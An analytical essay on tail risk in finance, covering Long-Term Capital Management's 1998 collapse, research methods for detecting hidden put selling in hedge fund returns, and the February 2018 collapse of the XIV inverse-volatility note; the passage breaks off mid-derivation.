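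MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, a study based on interviews with LTCM's partners and rivals, describes a real trade of this type. LTCM used $100–125 million of its own capital to support a $5 billion position and made $35 million in eight months or less, a gain of 0.7 percent on the position but 28 to 35 percent on the capital.

A pure convergence trade is certain to make money if the trader can hold it until the bonds mature. But lenders demand more collateral whenever the gap between the bonds widens. A trader with $40 million who is right that the gap will close still goes bust if it first widens to 0.40 points.

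### The collapse in numbers

The official account is the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators. At the end of 1997 LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors, which cut its capital by 36 percent to $4.8 billion, but it apparently kept its positions as large as before. According to MacKenzie, in August 1997 it had $126 billion of assets on $6.7 billion of capital, a leverage of about 19. In August 1998 it still held over $125 billion, more than 25 times the $4.8 billion of capital it had at the start of that year.

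Rosenfeld explained the decision to Reeder in the podcast *Inside Long Term Capital*. The partners saw fewer good trades and expected to earn only about 15 percent in 1998. They told the investors, who all asked to keep their money in the fund or add more.

By the end of July 1998 the fund had lost about 15 percent and had $4.1 billion in capital. On 17 August Russia devalued the ruble and stopped paying some of its debts. LTCM owned little in Russia, but investors around the world began selling anything risky or hard to trade and buying the safest bonds. On 21 August the fund lost about $550 million. Rosenfeld put this at 12 percent of its capital, compared with about 1.5 percent on its worst earlier day. Its losses for all of August were $1.8 billion, which left it with $2.3 billion and a leverage ratio of about 54.

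By 23 September LTCM was days from defaulting. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought its main creditors together, and fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion, none of it public money, in exchange for 90 percent of the fund. The old owners kept a stake worth about $400 million, and Edwards reported that the partners' share fell from $1.6 billion to about $30 million.

LTCM might have survived if it had kept the $2.7 billion it returned to investors at the end of 1997. It lost about $4.4 billion in 1998, so if it had started the year with $7.5 billion, it would have had about $3.1 billion left, although its leverage would still have been around 40 to 1. The extra capital might also have reduced the losses, since fear that LTCM would go bankrupt caused some of them.

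### What the risk models assumed

LTCM's partners made more cautious assumptions than their historical data implied. One of their largest bets was on the US swap spread, the gap between the fixed rate on interest-rate swaps (contracts to exchange fixed for floating interest payments) and the yield on government bonds. According to MacKenzie, the spread had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points a year, and the partners assumed 0.15. The correlations between their trades had been 0.1 or less over five years, and they assumed about 0.3. The model predicted annual volatility of 14.5 percent for the fund, but the actual figure was 11 percent.

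Long-Term Capital Management ran stress tests for a stock market crash, a default by Italy, a Chinese devaluation and the failure of Europe's monetary union. It bought what amounted to insurance against the Italian default and set aside cash in case lenders suddenly demanded more collateral.

The textbook *Risk Budgeting*, citing the finance professor Philippe Jorion, quotes figures that LTCM gave its investors. They show a standard deviation of $45 million a day and $206 million a month, on capital of about $5 billion. The monthly figure is the daily one multiplied by the square root of 21, the number of trading days in a month. That calculation is correct only if each day's result is independent of the day before, so it does not allow for one bad day leading to another.

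If returns follow a normal distribution, the 99 percent VaR for a month is 2.33 × $206 million, or about $480 million. August's loss was almost four times as large and 8.7 standard deviations from zero. A normal distribution would not be expected to produce a month that bad even once in the lifetime of the universe, so the model was wrong about how often such months happen. Michael Mussa, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a reporter for The Independent's *Crash* that the markets' moves were "ten standard deviations out" and that, under the model, such an event should happen once in a thousand years. These two figures are inconsistent, because a once-in-a-thousand-years month is only about 3.8 standard deviations from the average.

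The moves in individual markets were less extreme than LTCM's total loss. The US swap spread averaged 0.64 percentage points in September 1998, a little over two standard deviations above the level of around 0.30 where LTCM's model expected it to settle. A fund with many unrelated bets could have survived several moves like that, but LTCM's bets lost money together, and the correlations between them rose to about 0.7.

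The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that LTCM was diversified across global markets but "not very well diversified as to strategy". Nearly all its trades were bets that investors would become calmer. It made this bet in a dozen countries, using assets as different as Danish mortgage bonds, American swaps and options on British shares. The fund usually held the asset that was harder to sell or more likely to default, and sold short the safer one. It also sold options, which insure their buyers against turbulence.

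### How optimizing can produce something like a sold option

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, argued that LTCM's way of choosing its positions made the problem worse because the fund relied on a short stretch of recent history and used the same covariance matrix both to choose positions and to measure their risk. Risk models use this matrix to record how much each asset varies and how closely each pair moves together.

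Suppose a corporate bond and a government bond each have a standard deviation of 5 percent a year, and their correlation has recently been 0.99. Buying the corporate bond and selling the government bond short gives a position with a standard deviation of

√(2 × 5² × (1 − 0.99)) ≈ 0.7 percent a year.

If the trade earns 1 percent a year, leverage of about 21 gives a return of 21 percent with a standard deviation of 15 percent, which looks very good. But if the correlation over a longer period is really 0.80, the standard deviation is 3.2 percent without leverage and about 67 percent with it.

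An error like this matters more when the trader chooses the trades using the same data. A program that searches for the most profit per unit of risk picks the trades that look safest, so it tends to pick those whose risk the recent data understate. A typical example is a trade on two bonds whose prices moved together during a calm period. It makes small, steady gains until the prices diverge. Jorion compared such positions to selling options.

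How far this describes LTCM is uncertain. MacKenzie argued that mathematical models mattered less to its trading than most people think, because many of the price gaps were visible without them. Rosenfeld said that the partners never made a trade solely because a model favored it. They added safety margins to the risk model, but an assumed standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.12 is only a quarter higher, whereas the true figure in the example is more than four times the measured one.

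LTCM also sold actual options. In 1997 the prices of five-year options on the S&P 500 implied volatility of 20 percent a year or more, although the index's recent volatility had been only 10 to 13 percent. LTCM sold many of these options and hedged against movements in the index. The price of such an option on $100 of shares rises by about 80 cents for each extra percentage point of expected volatility. When expected volatility rose from 23 to 30 percent in 1998, the seller lost almost $6 per $100 of shares, years before the options expired.

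### What outsiders could have worked out

LTCM's returns alone gave very little evidence about its risk of disaster. By the end of 1997 the fund had traded for 47 months without a disaster, so by the rule of three its disaster rate could have been as high as 6.4 percent a month, or one every sixteen months. Reeder counts eight losing months in the first 42, but the losses were small.

Lenders received balance sheets that showed LTCM's leverage. A 4 percent loss on assets, after any gains on short sales, wipes out a fund with $25 of assets for each dollar of capital. But the ratio was not alarming by Wall Street's standards. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, put LTCM's ratio at 28, compared with 34 for Goldman Sachs, 30 for Merrill Lynch and 22 for Morgan Stanley. The comparison understated LTCM's risk, because the securities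 firms held less volatile assets and had other sources of income.

Even a full list of positions might not have been enough to show the fund's risk. LTCM claimed its fund was about as risky as owning the S&P 500 without borrowing, and the Working Group thought LTCM's lenders may have believed this or had models that gave similar answers. A better test would have been to ask what each position would do if everybody wanted cash at once. LTCM told potential investors its basic strategy, so they could have asked this without seeing any trades. They would have learned which way the fund would move but not how far, because the size of the move depended on how many other traders held the same positions.

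LTCM dealt with about 75 lenders and some 50 derivatives counterparties (the firms on the other side of its swaps and options), and each saw mainly its own business with the fund. The Working Group found that they accepted minimal disclosure because of the partners' stature, the fund's impressive record and the chance to profit from a relationship with it. Regulators told the GAO that firms had also relaxed their standards in good times and competed for hedge fund business. LTCM negotiated trades with no initial margin. Feldman (2000), reviewing Roger Lowenstein's *When Genius Failed*, reports Lowenstein's view that the banks had no idea how much LTCM owed in total and relied on the partners' reputations.

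The banks relied on the fund's track record instead of the information they needed to judge that record. Some lost money as a result, because several had also invested in the fund. According to the University of Houston's *Case Study*, UBS took a $700 million charge and Dresdner Bank a $145 million charge.

LTCM's partners had put most of their wealth into the fund, whereas Foster and Young's unskilled manager gambles with other people's money. The partners' investment could have reassured an outsider, but while it is good evidence that they were sincere, it is not evidence that they were right.

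### Selling tail risk, or a run on the fund

Brookings' *Bailing Out the Billion Bettors* gives an early version of the tail-risk reading, describing LTCM's formulas as giving a very high probability of small gains and a very low probability of a big loss. On this reading, the extra yield on assets that are hard to sell compensates investors for holding them in a panic. LTCM earned that yield for four years before the panic came. If this is right, its losses should track general fear in the markets, and similar funds should also suffer in other panics.

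MacKenzie accepted that there was a panic but argued that imitation made it far worse for LTCM. LTCM's success drew in other hedge funds and bank trading desks, which found many of the same trades. In January 1998 one new fund raised $700 million in a month from investors who could not get into LTCM. The imitation probably helped LTCM at first, since more buyers of the cheap asset made the prices converge faster. Part of LTCM's good record may therefore have come from the crowding that later hurt it.

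Firms with trades similar to LTCM's began to sell in July 1998, when Salomon's new owner closed the bank's US arbitrage desk and quickly sold its positions. After Russia's default, other traders with losses also sold, and each sale widened the price gaps they had bet would narrow, causing more losses. Some people blamed the selling on VaR limits, which force a trading desk to cut its positions when its measured risk gets too high, but Jorion disputed this in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*.

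In September LTCM itself faced a run. MacKenzie pointed out that August's loss was not fatal, because the fund still had about $4 billion in cash and credit and was using only $2.1 billion to finance its positions. On 2 September Meriwether sent the investors a private letter about the losses, and it was on the internet within minutes. Hurricane bonds pay well unless a hurricane strikes, and LTCM was known to own them. Their price fell 20 percent that day, although hurricanes had not become any more likely.

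Banks that had bought options from LTCM also had a reason to quote high prices for them, since higher prices let the banks collect more collateral before the fund failed. LTCM lost around $1 billion on the options in September, nearly half of its losses that month.

If imitators and a run did the damage, prices should have moved most where LTCM and its imitators had bet, even among similar markets. MacKenzie checked this:

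| Market | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | LTCM's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected volatility, US shares | 23.0% | 30.3% | Sold options |
| Expected volatility, UK shares | 22.9% | 32.4% | Sold options |
| Expected volatility, Japanese shares | 25.6% | 30.3% | None |
| Swap spread, US | 0.41 points | 0.64 points | Bet on a fall |
| Swap spread, UK | 0.52 points | 0.92 points | Bet on a fall |
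| Swap spread, France | 0.17 points | 0.23 points | Bet on a rise |
| Swap spread, Japan | 0.34 points | 0.41 points | Neutral |

MacKenzie found price data for nine of LTCM's thirteen major positions, and all nine moved as the imitation theory predicts. Five of them moved in ways that a general flight to safety does not explain.

I would not rely on this too heavily, though. The prices came from JWM Partners, the fund started afterwards by Meriwether and several colleagues, who had an interest in the result. The contrast is also smaller in percentage terms. The British spread rose by 77 percent and the American one by 56 percent, compared with 35 percent in France and 21 percent in Japan.

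Later panics give mixed evidence on MacKenzie's account. Investors also rushed to safety after the attacks of September 2001, when perhaps a tenth as much money was in these trades. JWM Partners broke even that month, as his account predicts, but the fund was also smaller and less leveraged than LTCM. In 2008 it lost 40 percent despite its lower leverage and closed, so the strategy could lose heavily without LTCM's size or fame.

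### How the positions fared after the rescue

If forced selling had pushed prices too far, the positions should have recovered once it stopped. A recovery would show that LTCM was mostly right about where prices would end up, but it would not rule out tail risk, since Capital Decimation Partners also recovered in October and November 1998.

The positions recovered, but the amount is disputed. Edwards cited reports that the fund made more than $700 million in the months after the rescue, or about 18 percent of its new capital. The banks finished selling the portfolio in December 1999 and, according to Reeder, earned about 10 percent on their money. If so, the fund regained only around a tenth of the $4.4 billion it had lost.

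Rosenfeld, a partner in the fund, believes that holding the positions longer would have done much better. Warren Buffett had offered to take over the fund with Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG, putting in almost $4 billion, but the deal fell through. Rosenfeld calculated that Buffett would have doubled his money in a year by leaving the positions alone. That would have recovered nearly the whole loss, but it is Rosenfeld's own estimate and was never tested.

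LTCM's trade in Royal Dutch and Shell shows how a correct bet could still be ruinous. The two companies shared one stream of profits in a fixed ratio, but Royal Dutch shares traded at a premium of about 8 percent in 1997. LTCM bet that the premium would shrink. The premium instead rose above 17 percent during the crisis and did not vanish until the spring of 2001, more than a year after the banks had finished selling.

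Rosenfeld's group had survived a similar shock at Salomon. On 20 October 1987, the day after the stock market crash, it lost its whole profit for the year in an hour. The bank let it keep trading, and Rosenfeld called that week's trades the best the group ever made. The important difference in 1998 was that LTCM had no rich parent company.

The two readings are less opposed than they look. The panic that started the losses was a risk LTCM had been paid to take. The crowding and the run made that risk much bigger than the fund's own history suggested, and its leverage left it unable to wait for prices to recover. I think the tail-risk reading explains why LTCM was vulnerable, and the run explains why losses in August led to a collapse in September.

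Estimates of investors' returns differ. Rosenfeld said that the average investor earned 19 percent a year including 1998, and that only ten lost money. But someone who invested $100 at the start and received an average share of the 1997 payout would have got back about $102 then and had about $15 left after the rescue. That is a return of about 4 percent a year, less than safe government debt paid. Both figures could be right if outside investors received more than a proportional share of the payout while the partners left their own money in.

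Rosenfeld now thinks such trades belong in portfolios with very little borrowing. He said a fund cannot make good money for six years and then get "cleaned in the seventh".

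## Finding hidden put selling in hedge fund returns

LTCM's lenders received balance sheets, but many hedge fund investors get little more than a monthly return. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect put selling from returns alone.

### Rising and falling months

A fund's beta measures its sensitivity to the market. A fund with a beta of 0.5 tends to move 0.5 percent when the market moves 1 percent. One beta cannot describe a put seller, who gains little when the market rises and loses a lot when it falls. Lo therefore used 47 months of returns from 1996 to 1999 to estimate two betas for each type of hedge fund, one for months when the S&P 500 rose and one for months when it fell.

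| Type of fund | Beta in rising months | Beta in falling months |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging-market equity | 0.16 | 1.49 |
| Distressed companies | −0.11 | 0.58 |
| Event-driven (mergers, bankruptcies and similar) | −0.01 | 0.43 |
| Merger arbitrage | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Futures trading | 0.18 | 0.13 |

In months when the S&P 500 rose 5 percent, emerging-market funds did only about 0.8 percentage points better than in a flat month. When it fell 5 percent, they did about 7.5 points worse. Someone who saw only the rising months would have thought these funds had almost no exposure to American shares.

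The emerging-market estimates are rough, with standard errors of about 0.5 each. The gap between them is therefore less than two standard errors, and August 1998 probably had a large influence on it. The gap for event-driven funds is smaller but much more certain, at more than four standard errors.

The test detects put selling in a fund known to do it. The same regression on the monthly returns of Capital Decimation Partners (CDP) from 1992 to 1999 gives a beta of about 0.6 in rising months and 1.8 in falling ones.

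### Funds that move together only in a crisis

Investors often spread their money over many hedge funds because the funds' returns seem unrelated. Lo used a simple model to show how this can go wrong. Each fund's return has a part of its own and a common shock, which is zero in almost every month. In Lo's example the shock arrives with a probability of 0.1 percent a month, and its variance is ten times that of the fund's own part. For two funds with no other market exposure, the correlation over all months is

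(0.001 × 10) / (0.001 × 10 + 1) = 0.0099,

or almost nothing. In the month of the shock it is 10/(10 + 1), or 0.91.

Suppose an investor holds 20 such funds in equal amounts, and each fund's own part has a standard deviation of 2 percent a month. In ordinary months the funds' ups and downs mostly cancel out, so the portfolio's standard deviation is about 0.45 percent. In the month of the shock it is about 6.3 percent, fourteen times as high.

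More data would hardly help, because a shock of this kind arrives about once in 83 years. Lo calculates that the variance of the shock would have to be about 100 times the variance of the part of returns specific to each fund before the overall correlation reached even 10 percent. A low correlation between funds is therefore weak evidence that they will not all lose money at once.

### Using option returns as a yardstick

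Agarwal and Naik (2004), in *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds*, compared funds with options directly. They calculated the monthly return from buying put options on the S&P 500 and selling them a month later, then added it to an ordinary regression:

fund return = a + b × market return + c × return on buying puts + error

They also included call options and standard investments such as shares and bonds. A negative c means that the fund tends to gain when put buyers lose, and vice versa, as a put seller does. Suppose a put loses half its value in a quiet month and gains 400 percent in a crash. A fund with a c of −0.03 would earn 1.5 percent from this exposure in the quiet month and lose 12 percent in the crash.

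Agarwal and Naik found that the returns of many equity-oriented hedge fund strategies resembled those from selling a put on the market index. They concluded that portfolio methods that measure risk by standard deviation underestimate the tail risk in these funds.

A fund can have the return pattern of a put seller without trading options. In merger arbitrage, a fund buys shares in a company that has agreed to a takeover and earns the small gap between the market price and the offer. If the stock market drops sharply, more deals collapse and the fund takes large losses. *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments* (Jurek and Stafford, 2013) cites a 2001 study by Mitchell and Pulvino, which found that merger arbitrage returns resemble those from selling index puts. Funds that buy the debt of weak companies have a similar exposure, because those companies are the first to fail in a recession.

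Option factors are an imperfect test for hidden put selling. Jurek and Stafford pointed out that Agarwal and Naik's "out-of-the-money" puts had strikes only 1 percent below the index. Like the currency options that Burnside and colleagues used, these puts cover ordinary falls as well as crashes, so a fund's coefficient may describe its behavior in mild declines better than its tail risk. *Gamma Trading Skills in Hedge Funds* (2018) adds that standard option factors may not accurately replicate what hedge funds do.

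### Copying the whole industry with index puts

Jurek and Stafford tried to replicate the hedge fund industry's returns by selling puts, rather than by running a regression. Each month from January 1996 to December 2010, a hypothetical portfolio sold one S&P 500 put with about seven weeks to expiry, kept its capital in safe debt, and bought the put back a month later. They tried four strikes, which averaged between 4 and 13 percent below the index and were set further below it when traders expected bigger swings.

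For each strike, they chose the leverage that made the portfolio's average return equal the average pre-fee return of a broad hedge fund index. Leverage of 1 means holding enough capital to pay the put buyer even if the stock index falls to zero. The nearest strike needed leverage of 1.7 and the furthest needed 3.6. CDP's leverage was about 7.

One of the portfolios made its first trade on 31 January 1996, when the S&P 500 was at 636.02. It sold a put with a strike of 610 for $2.375. Covering the largest possible loss would have taken $603.56, so at a leverage of 2 the portfolio put up half of that, $301.78. A month later it bought the put back for $1.875. The gain of 50 cents, plus $1.315 of interest, was a return of 0.6 percent. If the index had instead fallen 20 percent by the option's expiration, the portfolio would have lost about a third of its capital.

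Jurek and Stafford set the leverage to match the average return, so that match is not evidence of put selling. The timing of gains and losses is a better test. The put portfolios and the hedge fund index both fell in 1998 and 2008, were flat after the internet bubble burst, and rose in the booms. Standard models based on shares, bonds and similar factors left an annual return of 7 to 10 percent on the index unexplained, which investors could easily have taken for skill.

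They also chose the leverage using data up to June 2003 and tested the portfolios on the next seven and a half years, which included the financial crisis. For twelve equity-related hedge fund indices, the standard models underestimated returns by 2.1 to 8.8 percentage points a year. The put portfolios' average return differed significantly from the funds' in only one case, where the puts did better. The method worked poorly for macro and futures funds, whose returns depend little on the stock market.

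Some of their own results support the standard models, which explained 68 to 82 percent of the quarterly variation in the hedge fund index, while the put portfolios explained a little over half on average. When a regression included both, the puts added no significant explanatory power. Jurek and Stafford argued that the standard models fit so well only when they include a large constant return, which nobody could earn by copying the models' investments. Without it, the standard models explained an average of 55 percent of the variation and the puts 50 percent. So the quarterly movements do not clearly favor either explanation, and the case for put selling depends on how well it accounts for the high average return.

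If the put portfolios are a good description of hedge funds, investors should have demanded far more than the return of about 3 percent a year above the safe rate that a usual beta calculation gives. That calculation assumes that each investor holds a tiny amount of hedge funds, but Ivy League endowments had about 40 percent of their assets in alternative investments in 2010. In a crash, such an investor loses on both shares and hedge funds. Jurek and Stafford's model gives a required return of 6.9 to 8.7 percent for an endowment with a large allocation. Hedge funds earned a little over 6 percent after fees, so investors did not clearly earn more than the risk required, and may have earned less.

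Before management costs, the put portfolios earned 3.5 to 4 percent a year more than investors received from the matching hedge funds. The hedge funds' true returns were probably lower than the databases show, because of survivorship bias and because successful funds add their past records when they join.

### Smoothed returns

All of these comparisons are harder when funds report smoothed returns, whether on purpose or because their price estimates for rarely traded assets lag behind the market. In *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns*, Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004) modelled reported returns as a mixture of true returns from the current and previous months.

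Suppose a fund reports 50 percent of each month's true return at once, 30 percent a month later and 20 percent the month after that. A true loss of 20 percent then appears as losses of 10, 6 and 4 percent. If the true returns are independent from month to month, the reported standard deviation is only 62 percent of the real one, which raises the Sharpe ratio by about 60 percent. Regressing the reported returns on the same month's market return would give half of the fund's true beta.

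Smoothing can be detected because it makes each month's return partly predictable from the previous one. Lo compared ten mutual funds with twelve hedge funds. The correlation between one month's return and the next was at most 12 percent for the mutual funds, but above 40 percent for several of the hedge funds. Eight of the hedge funds had statistically significant correlations over six months, and none of the mutual funds did. The two merger arbitrage funds, which hold exchange-traded shares, showed no sign of smoothing.

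Getmansky and colleagues found that smoothing varied a lot by strategy in a sample of 908 hedge funds, and they concluded that hard-to-trade assets were the most likely cause. An honest manager can therefore have smooth returns, but those returns are still a reason to ask about tail risk, because a fund that sells such assets in a panic will get less than their last estimated value.

### Scoring each fund by its worst months

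Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2017), in *Tail risk in hedge funds*, scored each fund on its last 24 monthly returns. They calculated the share of the fund's two worst months that were also among the stock market's two worst, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. They then multiplied this share by the ratio of the fund's average loss in its two worst months to the market's average loss in its own two worst.

In 2007 and 2008 the market's worst months were September and October 2008, with falls of 9.24 and 17.23 percent, or 13.2 percent on average. A fund that lost 20 percent in October 2008 and 10 percent in some other month would score

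0.5 × 15 / 13.2 = 0.57.

The sample was 6,281 equity-oriented hedge funds from 1996 to 2012, and the average score was 0.38. Emerging-market funds averaged 0.51, while funds that aim to be independent of the stock market averaged 0.12.

Among funds with nonzero scores, the fifth with the highest scores earned 1.17 percent above the safe rate in the following month. Funds that scored zero earned 0.49 percent. Part of the gap arose because the high-scoring funds were more exposed to the overall market. After adjusting for this and six other common factors, the gap was 0.39 percentage points a month, or 4.68 points a year.

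High scorers lost much of this advantage in crashes. In October 2008 they did 16.81 points worse than the funds that scored zero, about as much as the raw gap would earn them in two years. Over the six months when the market fell by more than 10 percent, they did 8.8 points worse on average. We would expect this if part of their high return was compensation for bearing crash risk.

### Checking the scores against disclosed holdings

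Agarwal and colleagues compared some scores with what the funds owned. American regulators require investment firms with more than $100 million in listed securities to disclose their holdings every quarter, and the researchers matched these filings to 793 hedge fund firms. As expected, firms holding shares that tended to crash with the market had higher scores, but this explained only about 5 percent of the differences in scores between firms.

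The filings include options that a firm has bought but not options it has sold, so the researchers couldn't check directly for put selling. They looked at bought puts instead and found that firms with more of them had lower scores. This supports the measure but doesn't show whether any high-scoring firm was selling puts.

Some tail risk comes from a fund's lenders and does not depend on what the fund owns. Thirty-nine of the funds used Lehman Brothers as their prime broker, the bank that lends to a fund and holds its assets. In the year before Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008, their average score was 0.39, compared with 0.45 for similar funds with other brokers. In the following year, their average was 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the similar funds. An investor could not have learned about this danger from the earlier scores.

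### Measuring crash risk from individual stocks

Even when the market is calm, some companies' shares crash every month. Jiang and Kelly (2012), in *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns*, used a measure of crash risk that Kelly had built from these crashes. It pools the daily returns of all American shares in a month and keeps the worst 5 percent. The further these returns fall below the 5 percent cutoff on average, the higher the measure. It had a correlation of 58 percent with the price of insurance against extreme falls in the S&P 500.

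Jiang and Kelly then estimated how each fund's returns responded to unexpected rises in this measure over the previous two years, after allowing for the market's return. They studied 6,252 funds between 1994 and 2009. The fifth of funds that were hurt most when crash risk rose later earned 0.85 percent a month above the safe rate, compared with 0.36 percent for the fifth that were hurt least. Adjusting for the usual factors widened the gap slightly to 0.53 percentage points a month, or about 6 percent a year. Adding Agarwal and Naik's option returns made little difference.

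The two scoring methods give different results for funds that borrow. Agarwal and colleagues found higher tail risk in these funds, while Jiang and Kelly found it in funds that do not borrow. Both found more of it in funds that lock up investors' money longer. The methods probably capture somewhat different risks, so a low score on one should not reassure an investor much.

An earlier draft by Jiang and Kelly reported that 87 percent of the most exposed funds were still in that group a month later. This is weaker evidence of a stable trait than it appears, because the two estimates share 23 of their 24 months of data.

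### Losses in 1998 and 2008

Jiang and Kelly found better evidence of stability in two crises almost ten years apart. They took 603 funds that survived 1998 and were still open in June 2007, and compared their returns from August to December 1998 with their returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Each extra 1 percent a fund lost in 1998 was associated with an extra loss of 0.56 percent in the later crisis. The relationship held after they controlled for market beta. It also held after they controlled for size, age, fees and other characteristics, though the slope fell to 0.37.

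This is good evidence that some funds keep taking the same kind of risk, but investors could not have used it to forecast a particular fund's loss with much confidence. Losses in 1998 explained about 9 percent of the differences in performance between funds in the later crisis. The sample also omits every fund that failed between the two crises, including any that failed because of their 1998 losses, and nobody knows how much adding them would change the result.

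Agarwal and colleagues' scores succeeded over a shorter horizon, since their figure for October 2008 compares funds ranked at the end of September. But September had already been a very bad month, which helped the scores separate the funds. Investors who wanted to leave before the crisis would have needed the warning earlier. All of these samples end between 2009 and 2012, so they cannot show whether the measures would have predicted losses in March 2020.

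### When a fund has not had its bad month

A fund's returns cannot show how much it would lose in a bad month if it has never been through one. CDP, which sold puts, lost 18.3 percent in August 1998. A regression that separated rising and falling markets over the previous 79 months would have given it a beta of about 0.5 in rising months and 0.2 in falling ones, so the fund would have looked safer in falling markets than in rising ones. The S&P 500's biggest monthly fall in that period was 5.3 percent, and CDP lost just 0.1 percent that month.

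The other methods try to get around this by using information about crashes from other sources. Jiang and Kelly take it from individual shares, and Agarwal and Naik take it from option prices, which move even when there is no crash. A put seller usually loses a little when traders become more fearful, and a regression can pick that up in a calm period. The regression will miss a fund that smooths its returns, has only just started selling puts, or, like the manager who fakes skill in Foster and Young's example, sells options that expire before the end of the month.

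Jurek and Stafford rely the most on information from outside the fund's returns, because an option contract specifies what the seller owes at every level of the stock index. If a fund behaves like one of their portfolios, an investor can calculate its loss in any crash. The difficulty is choosing the portfolio. Two of the portfolios that matched the hedge fund index well over the fifteen years carried different risks. The first had strikes averaging 7 percent below the stock index and leverage of 2.0, while the second had strikes averaging 13 percent below and leverage of 3.6. If the stock index fell by 20 percent before the options expired, the first would lose about 28 percent of its capital and the second about 29 percent. If it fell by 40 percent, the first would lose about 71 percent and the second would lose everything and still owe money.

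## The inverse-volatility note XIV, 2010–2018

XIV was an exchange-traded note, a debt security that trades like a share. Its issuer, the bank Credit Suisse, published the formula for its value, so anyone could read its strategy, whereas hedge fund investors often have to guess a fund's strategy from its returns. XIV made money when the American stock market was calm. It rose almost elevenfold from its launch in November 2010 to Friday 2 February 2018, then lost 96 percent the following Monday.

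### How a note can earn money from calm

The VIX measures expected volatility in American shares. It is calculated from the prices of S&P 500 options with about a month to run, so it jumps when investors rush to insure against a fall. Nobody can buy the VIX itself, but traders can buy and sell VIX futures, contracts whose payoff depends on the VIX's level on a set date.

VIX futures usually cost more than the current VIX because they pay off in a panic, and buyers will pay extra for that. Later futures cost more than earlier ones about 84 percent of the time, according to Barchart's *Volatility Looks Dead*. Suppose the VIX is at 12 and a one-month future costs 13. If the VIX doesn't move, the future drifts down to 12, and someone who sold it gains about 8 percent.

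XIV gave its holders the seller's side of this trade. Its value followed an index of VIX futures with an average of one month to run:

new value = old value × (1 + interest − daily change in the futures index) − fee

The interest was the rate on three-month US government debt, and the fee was 1.35 percent a year, according to the pricing supplement from Credit Suisse (2014). Adjusted for a ten-for-one split in 2011, the note's value moved as follows:

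| Date | Value of one note |
|---|---|
| 29 November 2010 (launch) | $10.00 |
| November 2011 | about $6.40 |
| 3 March 2014 | $29.12 |
| 2 February 2018 | $108.37 |
| 5 February 2018, after the close | $4.22 |
| 15 February 2018 (final value) | $5.99 |

XIV gained about 39 percent a year from its launch to 2 February 2018. Murray and Sammon (2026) calculate in *Measuring Longer-Horizon Leveraged ETF Performance* that a dollar invested in November 2011 was worth 94 cents when the note ended.

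In January 2012 the blog VIX and More (2012) pointed out that XIV was below its launch price, and the note dropped sharply again in 2015 and 2016. It recovered each time, but its record did not include a day on which the futures nearly doubled. By the rule of three, about 1,800 trading days without such a day are consistent, at 95% confidence, with one occurring as often as every two and a half years.

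### Why a doubling ends the note

If the futures index rose 10 percent in a day, XIV lost 10 percent. If the index rose 100 percent in a day, the note became worthless and could not recover even if the futures fell back the next day. XIV also lost value in choppy markets. If the index rose 25 percent and then fell 20 percent, it ended where it started, but a $100 note fell to $75 and recovered only to $90.

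The daily formula also forced the issuer to trade. Suppose holders own $100 of the note and the issuer has hedged by selling $100 of futures. The futures rise 10 percent. The note is now worth $90, but the futures the issuer has sold are worth $110, so it must buy back $20 of them to get to the right size. Murray and Sammon give the general formula for the required purchase:

purchase = L × (L − 1) × assets × daily change

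Here L is the fund's exposure, which is −1 for XIV. The first two terms multiply to 2 both for XIV and for a fund with an exposure of +2, which aims for double the daily return on the futures. So after a rise in the futures, inverse funds and leveraged long funds all had to buy futures, and they did so at the same time of day.

### 5 February 2018

Share prices had started falling after strong figures on US wages. On Monday 5 February the S&P 500 lost 4.2 percent and the VIX rose from 17.31 to 37.32, according to Option Strategist's *XIV*. BIS's *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) called the VIX's rise the largest in a day since the 1987 crash and estimated that it far exceeded the change in expected volatility. Maizels's *Is the tail wagging the dog?* (2018), on the Bank of England's staff blog, noted that similar measures for interest rates and currencies moved much less.

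The funds bought VIX futures just before publishing their values at 4:15 p.m. Other traders knew this, and the BIS found signs that they began bidding up the futures at about 3:30. At 4:08 buyers took 115,862 contracts in one minute, roughly a quarter of the market. Dealers who sold futures to the funds protected themselves by selling S&P 500 futures, which pushed share prices down further.

The fullest account of the note itself is in the Second Circuit's *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), a US appeals court ruling on a lawsuit by XIV's investors. Its facts come from the investors' complaint, which the court had to take as true at that stage. By 4 p.m. the note's calculated value had fallen from $108.37 to $72.59. Within the next fifteen minutes Credit Suisse bought more than 105,000 futures. The value fell to about $20 by 4:09 and to just over $4 by 4:15. (The BIS put the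 fall at 84 percent, but a final value of $4.22 makes it 96 percent.)

Holders had little warning from the market. The note last traded at $99 just before 4 p.m., well above its calculated value. For the hour after 4:09, the published value updated only sporadically and stood at about $24 to $27, and investors bought more than $700 million of XIV, believing it had survived.

XIV's terms let Credit Suisse end the note if its value fell to 20 percent or less of the previous day's close, a threshold of $21.67. Credit Suisse (2018) announced the termination the day after the note fell below that level and later paid holders $5.99 a note. Investors lost about $1.8 billion. Credit Suisse said that it had no trading losses on the note, although it held a 32 percent stake, according to Reuters' *Credit Suisse says suffers no loss from VelocityShares fall* (2018).

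### How much of the rise the funds caused

Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen blamed the collapse on the funds' forced rebalancing combined with their large share of the futures market. Each time the funds bought futures, they pushed up the price, which cut the funds' value and forced them to buy more. The CFA Institute summarizes the study in *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products*.

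A simple model shows why size mattered so much. Suppose that each 1-point rise in the futures forces purchases that raise the price by a further m points. If the futures would have risen by r₀ without the funds, the total rise is

r = r₀ / (1 − m)

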